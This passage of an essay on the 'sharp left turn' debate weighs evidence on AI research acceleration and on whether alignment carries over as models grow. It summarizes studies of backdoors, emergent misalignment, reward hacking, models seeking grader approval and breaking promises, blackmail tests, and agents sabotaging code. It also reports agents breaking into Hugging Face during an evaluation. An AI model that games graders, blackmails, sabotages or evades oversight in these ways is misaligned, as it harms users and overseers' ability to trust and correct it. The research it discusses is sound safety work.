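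| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Anyone watching only the loss would have missed one of the largest gains of the period. Public curves also lag behind what companies have. The last row shows that Anthropic's strongest internal model was nearly seven points ahead of its best released one.

### What the curves can reveal about the jump claim

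A sudden gain across most fields would show up in an index built from many benchmarks, provided models weren't already scoring near the maximum on them. No such gain has appeared in released models. The rate of progress has changed by a factor of about two or three on most measures, far less than the 100,000-fold change that Pope attributes to culture. This is good evidence against the view that ordinary training regularly produces huge, broad jumps.

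A capabilities index is weaker evidence about a jump that hasn't happened yet. Its units depend on the statistical model behind it, much as the units of IQ do, so equal steps on the index may not have equal effects in the world. An average can also rise because models improve greatly in a few fields that developers train for. And a benchmark normally tests a model for hours or days, so it provides little evidence about what a system could do if it kept learning for a year.

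Suppose each useful idea a system has leads, on average, to k more. If k is 0.9, one idea leads to an expected total of 10, counting itself, before the process dies out. At 0.95 the total is 20, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once k reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. A benchmark that tracked k would rise smoothly from 0.9 to 1.01, with no jump at the point where autonomous learning took off.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay argued the opposite. If each model is only 10% more capable than the last, the commenter wrote, alignment techniques that work on one should usually work on the next, and a sharp left turn without any warning would be surprising. Byrnes replied that this confuses two kinds of progress. People have improved language models by giving them more data, more layers and better training, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and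 no outside help. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the change from the first kind to the second, and thought in 2025 that it had not begun.

The commenter is right that steady growth should make us expect more steady growth. But who or what drives progress could change before the growth rate does, so it makes sense to look at the drivers directly.

### AI doing AI research

The first of the two takeoff routes in Pope's essay was AIs doing AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the point where they contribute more than people. The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data.

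According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

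If the contributions of people and AIs add together, AIs would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and everything else for the remaining 1.18. AIs would then be adding about 60% as much as everything else, which is more than halfway to the point where Pope expected things to change. The true share may be higher, because AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less than half the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas, and some of the gain comes from that. Tadepalli uses a model in which

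progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labor alone, for example by adding AI researchers, raises it by only 46%. If the two inputs grow together, labor accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. By this calculation, AIs are much further from matching people.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in *AI R&D-relevant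 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve.

The time it takes to run experiments also limits how much an AI gains from thinking faster. A participant in the 2023 discussion imagined a person who takes a week to design a training experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. If each experiment then runs for three weeks, the AI gets only about twice as many successes per day as the person.

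Whether the process could keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the usual test. Researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs and call the result r. If r is above 1, progress could keep speeding up without more hardware once AIs have taken over research on algorithms. If r is below 1, progress slows.

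Past data may exaggerate r, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 when researchers discover it, but by 4 once training runs are 1,000 times larger. AIs working with fixed hardware would get only the smaller gain. Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much, so the error is probably small. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

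### Algorithms, compute and data

Pope's case against a sudden jump relied heavily on no developer suddenly getting vastly more compute than any before. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to pay less attention to the compute in a training run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's pretraining losses and discusses how AI companies could use such measures to control their pace. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. He thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure.

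This weakens one of Pope's reassurances. If better algorithms produce most of the gains, a model could be much more capable than the last without a larger training run as a warning sign. Pope had already accepted that better algorithms were a more likely source of a jump.

But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Compute therefore still limits how quickly they can find better algorithms. The known pace of algorithmic progress is also far slower than the pace Pope estimated for culture. Davidson mentions rumors of efficiency gains of tenfold a year. Even at that rate, a 100,000-fold gain would take five years, and developers would release many models in that time.

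In Pope's other route, AIs seek out training data that gives them new abilities. Data has been important so far. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained small models with each combination and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's figure, so Patel and Han may have missed algorithms that help only at scale.

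Pope thought an AI could refine its existing data only to a limited extent before it needed new experiments. Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to judge an AI's progress by how much new data it has gathered, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and many useful findings are already in published papers that nobody has analyzed well. The datasets that Patel and Han tested improved partly because people collected more text and partly because they got better at choosing what to keep. An AI that was much better at choosing text could get more out of what it already had, without running any experiments.

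## Evidence from AI training: whether aims carry over as abilities grow

Developers also need to know whether a model keeps its aims as it improves, however fast that happens. Soares expects alignment to fail when abilities leap ahead. Other researchers expect almost the reverse, that what an AI learns about people's wishes will generalize further than its skills.

### Why preferences might reach further than skills

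The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Byrnes, summarizing this view, points out that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise reject plans that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Pope also expects alignment to carry over, and Millidge gives five reasons for thinking so:

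- Developers often use a *reward model* to score a language model's answers during training. It can be a small addition to a large model and still work well.
- An AI that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad and avoid it. Uncertainty is harder to handle when the AI is trying to achieve something.
- Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.
- People's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it. They seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one.
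- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

The point about reward models is weaker than it looks, because the small addition relies on everything the large model already knows. It shows that a capable model contains usable information about human values, but a model can have this information without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes without respecting them.

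A judge that is good enough for ordinary plans may also fail when a capable AI searches for plans that score highly. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets the top score by mistake. The chance of finding such a plan rises from about 1% for an AI that considers 10 plans to 63% for one that considers 1,000. Millidge accepts that an AI trained directly against a reward model could find the reward model's flaws. He also says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a system that acts partly from habit and partly from planning.

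### Pope's proposed test

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in AI, and forecast that none of the techniques would conflict catastrophically with any of the advances. The techniques include rewarding answers that people rate highly, and having a model rewrite text that it then trains on. The advances include better ways to divide compute between a model's size and its data, and systems that let a model look things up in a database. To test his forecast, Pope proposed picking one of the 88 possible pairs at random, applying the advance, and checking whether the alignment technique became less effective.

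Suppose a technique cuts harmful answers from 20% to 2% in an ordinary model. If it cuts them only to 5% in a model with a database, but adjusting its settings brings the rate back to 2%, this is the ordinary interference Pope expects. If no adjustment brings the rate below 20% in the model with a database, the interference is catastrophic. Pope's forecast made an exception for techniques that depend on details of a network's internal structure. He said people could start measuring this interference right away.

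Nobody seems to have published results from this test. Even a complete run would provide limited evidence, because many of the advances in Pope's essay are modest engineering improvements, such as storing numbers in fewer bits. A reader of the essay also suspected that his techniques work because they only have to change models slightly. Harder alignment problems may need stronger techniques that are easier to break.

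The closest thing to one of Pope's pairs is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). It builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice and colleagues found that models behave better after training on documents about well-behaved AIs and worse after training on documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI's researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the aligned action and another on the same number in which AIs chose the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

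On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In conversations, the versions trained on either kind of document had similar scores, at least as high as those of the version trained on neither. On agentic tasks, average scores didn't differ significantly. The alignment technique therefore had little lasting effect outside familiar situations. The ability training didn't make the models steadily worse, though, since scores on all but one of the conversation tests rose during reinforcement learning.

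Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, looked at how much correction models need as they grow. Canale found no earlier paper that measured this directly, and proposed the formula

B = aN^α,

where B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, N is a measure of capability such as model size, and a and α are numbers fitted to the data. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, alignment gets easier to afford when α is below 1 and harder when it is above 1.

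In open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed. A tenfold increase in N reduced the correction needed for false answers by about 11% and tripled it for risky attitudes. For *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, α was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. These results favor Pope's view, though the correction needed grew faster among the larger models.

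Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. General safety training without knowledge of the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five model sizes. This result is closer to Soares's concern, since the safety training didn't carry over to a situation it hadn't included.

Small models can also give a misleading trend. Suppose the correction needed for one risk grows as N^0.5, where N is model size, and the correction needed for another grows as N^1.5. If the second risk needs only 1% as much correction as the first in the smallest model, it will need as much as the first in a model 100 times as large, and 100 times as much as the first in a model 10,000 times as large.

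### Whether original work unsettles an AI's aims

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) reports Soares's explanation of why trained aims might not last as a model's abilities grow. The two men discuss a training plan that Karnofsky chose because it seemed fairly safe. In this plan, developers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, until it can do leading alignment research. They then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one human researcher, Alice. Both men agree that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

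Soares still expects the result to be dangerous:

1. The model can predict Alice's routine work from simple patterns. For example, when she finishes examining one neuron in a network, she moves on to another.
2. Once she has decoded all the neurons, she has to work out what to do next. She may ask what she is really trying to achieve and whether her method still serves it.
3. To follow her this far, the model needs habits that help with almost any goal, such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and reconsidering its aims. Without them it will wander, perhaps decoding the first neuron again.
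4. It is hard to separate changing a research plan to fit one's goals from changing the goals themselves. The model may therefore end up with aims that nobody intended.

The training data would contain many examples of people pursuing goals effectively, but fewer that show why people refrain from harming others. Alice doesn't murder strangers to fund her research, but someone secretly planning to take over the world wouldn't either, because murdering them would be a bad plan. The model could therefore predict her behavior without learning her reasons. Soares also thinks a model's mistakes in pursuing a goal tend to get corrected because they visibly stall its progress, whereas there would be no similar signal if its restraint weakened.

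Soares was about 85% confident in this argument. Karnofsky thought the danger was possible but much less likely, and gave two main objections. First, the model only has to avoid obviously unintended and dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. It might learn this from a realistic amount of training, even if it never fully shared human values. Second, research may need less reflection than Soares thought. An AI could be foolish in many ways, and never question its larger goals, but still do excellent work on alignment.

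Karnofsky thinks the disagreement about research matters more, because he would find reliable restraint much less plausible if research did require such deep reflection. Soares's confidence came largely from an imagined game. One player describes how a model's restraint could fail, the other names training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one has to propose something far-fetched. Soares admits it is hard to agree on a winner when the players make everything up.

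A later reviewer of the exchange sided more with Soares. The reviewer's own alignment work had prompted a lot of reflection on values, and the reviewer feared that an imitation of Alice could be too good to be safe or too poor to be useful. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes thinks this step is neither safe by default nor doomed, and would want to know how the AI learns before taking a firm view.

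Karnofsky also described evidence that should change each side's mind. He said Soares should be surprised if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributor to good alignment papers while still seeming silly in other ways and showing little sign of reflection. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of papers as interesting as those in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced no comparable work on alignment. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it easier to believe that a model can do original work without rethinking its goals. But mathematics has clearly stated problems and reliable ways to check answers, while Soares is concerned with research where the AI must work out what to do next.

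### When a bad lesson spreads

Experiments have shown that training on one narrow task can change a model's behavior much more widely. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without telling users about the flaws also gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced a similar effect with reward hacking. They gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. After 24 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers scored each model on a ten-measure scale, which included tests where the model could use blackmail to block the installation of a misalignment detector or frame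 a colleague for breaking financial rules.

Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The researchers then told some models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but scored about as well as models that never had. The wider misalignment therefore seems to have come from how the models interpreted cheating. This remedy, *inoculation prompting*, may not always work, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

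Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same lesson in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents, written by other models, that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, versus 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Some of the gap may have existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model worse on the blackmail test. Even excluding that test, the models that had seen the documents scored significantly worse.

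This is good evidence that a model can give the desired answers and then generalize badly from later training, as in Soares's OpenMind story. But the bad generalization came from rewarding the model for cheating, and a few steps of practice at cheating are very different from a broad leap in ability. Developers could prevent the damage by fixing the faulty tests or changing the instructions.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

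In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) followed a single system as its training continued, to find out whether it did what its developers intended or what it thought the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model on documents that made opposite claims. For example, one copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they will write in different styles. Contrasting the grader with users matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

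They applied this method to four stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for ability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later stages. Its choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

In another test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

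| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. The method also gave sensible results on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. In one, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In another, it rose from 2 points to 15.

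A model like this could pass every alignment test whose grader rewards good behavior, but behave differently when it predicts it won't be scored. Training against its bad behavior might only teach it more about what graders reward. This is the strongest experimental support here for the worry that alignment may be shallow in more capable models.

It doesn't show alignment breaking, though, because these versions of o3 had no safety training to break. Reinforcement learning also directly rewards attention to the grader, so reward-seeking could rise even if greater ability had no general effect. Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and the added documents may have changed the model in unintended ways.

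Something similar may have happened outside a controlled test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Alignment that carried over

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports the best result for the optimists. In one of the company's tests, where a model can resort to blackmail, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Newer models were therefore more capable and better behaved on this test.

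How Anthropic trained the models matters more than their perfect score on the test. When Anthropic trained a model on dilemmas very similar to those in the test, the model behaved better on that test but not on separate tests of alignment. This training made the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

Other training carried over much better. In one set of examples, the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, whereas in the blackmail test the AI must decide how to act itself. According to Claw Times, 3 million tokens (small pieces of text) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of training similar to the test, and the model also improved on other alignment tests. Documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs together cut misalignment by more than a factor of three, though they had nothing to do with blackmail.

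OpenAI's documents had a much smaller effect, perhaps because only ability training followed them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behavior, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could acquire different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Such documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later alignment training.

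These results count against the view that alignment training teaches only responses to familiar situations. They are less conclusive about the models' aims, because a capable model may recognize a well-known test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models chose the users' preference after working out that the conflict between that preference and the grader was a test. Newer models also fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents.

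### What would count as the failure Soares predicts

A model that sometimes cheats or lies is imperfectly aligned, but Soares predicts something more specific. An experiment would have to show four things to confirm it:

1. The model was well aligned beforehand, including on unfamiliar tests that it couldn't recognize as tests.
2. Its abilities then grew greatly in many areas.
3. Its alignment failed because of this growth, and not because developers had started to reward bad behavior.
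4. The methods that had aligned it before no longer worked, even after ordinary adjustments.

No result so far meets all four conditions. Jose and Stastny's models went wrong because of a faulty reward, and changing the instructions prevented this. The o3 run had no safety training. OpenAI's documents had little effect far from their own subject, so there was little alignment to lose. Anthropic's models improved on the blackmail test as they became more capable, which is the opposite of what Soares predicts, but their abilities did not leap suddenly.

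Byrnes argues that current language models can't settle the dispute because the change to autonomous learning hasn't happened yet. If he is right, the encouraging results are as inconclusive as the worrying ones. But researchers could test a smaller version of that change by taking a model with full safety training, letting one copy learn from its own work for several weeks without further alignment training, and giving it hidden tests along the way. Slow drift that a little retraining could fix would support Pope. Soares's view would have much stronger support if the model behaved well until its abilities spread to new fields, then behaved sharply worse and resisted the training that had worked before.

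## Whether either side changed position

None of the main participants seems to have reversed their view of the sharp left turn. But several now defend theirs with different arguments, and Pope has become more confident that alignment is manageable.

### Pope's later statements

Pope first called evolution a bad analogy for AGI in August 2022, eight months before his essay on the sharp left turn, and he has not softened his position since. He later wrote another essay with Nora Belrose, and in a reply to one of its critics he said that drawing conclusions about machine learning from evolution was like drawing conclusions about cheesy humor from dairy products.

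Pope did change his account of the human jump. He wrote in his 2023 essay that animals lose everything they have learned when they die. After Kulveit objected that many animals pass on information, Pope answered that the channels they use were already "at rough saturation". These channels give each generation a roughly fixed advantage over what its genes alone would provide, but they don't make knowledge grow faster across generations. Human culture did, because each generation could pass on more than it had received.

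This version fits the evidence from orangutans and chimpanzees much better. Pope also said that the human jump required a large unused resource, but that this might not have been enough. Other conditions probably mattered, such as learners who pay attention to other members of their species. He kept his conclusion because he doesn't think AI training has a similarly large overhang that developers could easily exploit.

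The concession weakens Pope's reply to Mowshowitz that the human jump was almost certain in any case, because that reply requires a cause sufficient to produce the jump. Pope can instead argue that sudden progress always needs a large overhang and that AI development has none. But the human jump is only one case, so it can't show that an overhang is always necessary.

Pope took a stronger position on alignment within two months of his essay. In the essay he expected existing techniques to keep working with some adjustment. In June 2023 he told the podcast AXRP (2023) that alignment "generalizes much further than capabilities". He gave the example that people don't know which proteins would start building molecular machines out of biology, but they do know that the resulting factory should not take anyone apart.

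The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people also learn general ways of doing science, which help them in unfamiliar fields. Pope agreed that AIs would eventually learn from data better than people do, but he thought they would still need data from each new field, and that people could use the same data to judge the AIs' plans.

Pope's example is easy because the harm is explicit in the question. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who largely shares Yudkowsky's views, raised a harder case in an October 2023 debate, which he published in 2026 as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* In his scenario, an AI proposes a DNA sequence, people approve it because it looks harmless, and it kills them. Pope replied that an AI becomes competent in a field only if its training data labels results as good or bad, and that people should be able to understand at least some of those labels.

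This reply works better for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis than for a DNA sequence. Few people could follow the proof, but the label "valid" is easy to understand, and validity is what the checker needs to establish. For a DNA sequence, a label such as "binds to its target" would leave out most of what people need to know.

In the same debate, Pope said that alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He meant this only in the sense that car suspension design is solved. A suspension from the 1960s would work badly in a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to design suspensions and can keep improving them along with the cars. Alignment is solved in this sense only if developers have time to improve their techniques between models, so Pope's optimism depends on his view that AI abilities won't suddenly leap ahead. He also acknowledged that he might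 be wrong and that alignment might turn out to be very hard.

Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, a February 2024 profile, reports that Pope put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He was more worried that a few people would control AI, or that they would use it for censorship and halt social progress.

Later that month he published a post against *counting arguments*, which don't rely on evolution. According to these arguments, a model with almost any goal could behave well in training in order to pursue that goal later. Since there are far more such goals than intended ones, training will probably produce a deceptive model.

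In a comment on the same subject, Pope replies that similar reasoning would prove that image generators draw a llama in their early layers and then delete it, because there are so many possible llamas. He thinks any extra internal step restricts the network's parameters, so networks with that step are rarer. One possible objection is that a goal, unlike a llama, helps a model work out what to do, but Pope answers that the machinery for working this out also restricts the parameters.

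The post on counting arguments was still his latest on LessWrong in April 2025.

### Evolution in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's main claim is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. No direct reply from Soares to Pope's essay has turned up, though one may exist. But the book's online supplement responds to the general objection that evolution and gradient descent are too different to compare.

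The book keeps the 2022 example of condoms. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the supplement finished in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the two processes differ in important ways. They argue that the differences make friendly AI less likely:

1. Natural selection had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and it could learn only a handful of bits per generation.
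2. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to make someone look like a friend was to make them a real one.
3. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns.
4. It can therefore produce friendly behavior without producing anything like friendship.

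The language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than 1,000 times the size of the human genome.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about empathy. They suspect that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, which would explain why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their own toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people in another way. They compare this to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood.

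These are reasonable guesses about how kindness evolved, and Yudkowsky and Soares present them as guesses. But the fact that gradient descent adjusts every parameter can also support optimism, since Pope thinks it gives developers much better control over a model than natural selection had over brains. Both sides can agree that gradient descent is very good at producing whatever behavior scores well. They disagree about whether training will distinguish a model that cares about people from one that imitates caring. The maze training failed to make a similar distinction, between doors and red things.

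The argument from differences also limits what the human case can show about AI. In 2022 Soares expected AI to repeat a human pattern. But if kindness depended on a narrow genome and on brains that resembled one another, the human case would be a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce. It could still show that a mismatch is possible, but the claim that AI will be less friendly than humans would then have to be based on facts about gradient descent.

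Neither of these pages addresses Pope's claim that culture caused the jump in human capabilities. The estimate of a few bits per generation even supports his premise that genes accumulate knowledge slowly.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also less definite about the speed of AI progress than Soares was in 2022. They guess that language models of 2024 relied on a vast number of fairly shallow patterns. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers with about four consecutive operations in each, so it can perform only about 500 operations in a row before it produces the next piece of text. They think newer models are less shallow. They say the remaining gap might close slowly as developers improve existing models, or overnight through a new design, and that predicting which is "not an easy call".

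This is not a retraction of the claim about a jump, but the argument about friendliness doesn't depend on a jump. Someone who accepts everything Pope wrote about culture would still have to answer that argument.

### Replies to the book

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticizes the book's argument that AIs will have strange motives and that these will lead to catastrophe. He discussed the issues at length with Soares, and was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay.

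Carlsmith thinks natural selection couldn't have made genetic fitness a human goal because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in its training, before developers shape its behavior. He accepts that a model can understand these ideas without caring about them, but thinks early understanding makes it more likely that the model will come to be motivated by them.

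Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the supplement by pointing out that you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. But Carlsmith gets some support from experiments by Li and colleagues, in which early documents shaped a model's later values. His point about natural selection is weaker, since our ancestors could have aimed for grandchildren without having the concept of fitness.

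He also complains that people who worry about alignment often count only the evidence that it is hard. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users in 2023. He argues that if this was evidence that alignment is hard, the absence of more such incidents should be evidence that it is easier. He adds that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to do so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task.

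Carlsmith's main argument is that an AI doesn't need perfect motives to be safe. An AI trusted to run the future without correction would need nearly perfect motives, but developers could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even if its reasons for refusing would seem odd to a person. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. As with corrigibility, human evolution provides little evidence about this plan.

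But Carlsmith shares much of the book's concern. He finds it plausible that AI motives will remain alien, and says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to reject power "seems extremely dangerous". He is more optimistic about the plan than Yudkowsky and Soares are, especially for AIs of intermediate ability that could help with alignment research.

Another reader of the book argued that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose what to reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar point earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thinks people could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were friendly and docile.

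One commenter complained that neither the book nor its online resources for that chapter answered this objection. A possible answer follows from the argument about genomes. Breeders also have to work through a small genome, so selecting dogs that act friendly may produce dogs that really are friendly, while gradient descent doesn't have this limit and could produce a convincing imitation of friendliness. If so, breeding would be too optimistic a model for AI training, and biological examples of any kind, including human evolution, would be weak evidence of how often training will go wrong.

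*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the familiar objection that evolution has no goals, but also describes a version of the argument that avoids it. In that version, evolution resembles a loss function, and humans don't try to minimize the loss, so AIs won't try to minimize theirs. Pope would accept this conclusion, since he told AXRP that GPT-4's goal is not to minimize its prediction error. But developers want a model that does what they intend, not one that cares about its loss, and the two sides can agree about loss functions while disagreeing about whether AIs will do what developers intend.

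### Krakovna and Byrnes

In comments from around January 2024, Krakovna still endorsed her group's breakdown of the sharp left turn and said that writing it had helped her understand the threat. But she now saw the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader account in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which DeepMind researchers published in November 2022. In that account, an AI either exploits flaws in its reward or, as the maze agent might, learns a wrong goal that fitted its training, and it ends up seeking power.

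The broader account includes Claim 1, that abilities generalize far, and Claim 3, that people fail to intervene. It doesn't require abilities to spread suddenly or all at once. It also leaves out the strong form of Claim 2, that alignment techniques are fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems. Krakovna thought the account probably needed a weaker form of that claim, that techniques fail in some way. For example, researchers' tools might miss a model's deceptive reasoning.

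This was hardly a reversal, since the group had set out to clarify Soares's claim, not defend it. But it makes human evolution less important to the argument, because someone could reject every lesson drawn from it and still accept the broader account.

Krakovna also said that the best language models seemed surprisingly unlikely to pursue goals single-mindedly, given how capable they were. She was unsure whether deceptive alignment would arise in such models, and thought their ability to deceive lagged a little behind their usefulness for alignment research. She wrote this before the o3 experiments on reward-seeking, so her view may have changed. No later statement by her about the sharp left turn has turned up.

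Byrnes had rejected evolution as a model for building AGI in 2021, before Soares published his argument, so he didn't need Pope to persuade him. He still rejected it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, where he used the story of Ev instead and ended up "mostly pessimistic". He thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision.

The table lists each person's first position and latest dated statement on these questions.

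| Person | First position | Latest dated statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Human evolution shows how abilities can outrun alignment (2022) | Supplement and book, August and September 2025 | Same conclusion, with more emphasis on how training differs from evolution |
| Pope | Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI (August 2022) | February 2024 | Same conclusion, with a revised account of the human jump and more confidence about alignment |
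| Krakovna | Divided the claim into parts without endorsing it (2022) | January 2024 | Keeps the parts but treats the sharp left turn as a special case |
| Byrnes | Evolution is a poor model for how people will build AGI (2021) | January 2025 | Still rejects the analogy, and supports the worry with one of his own |
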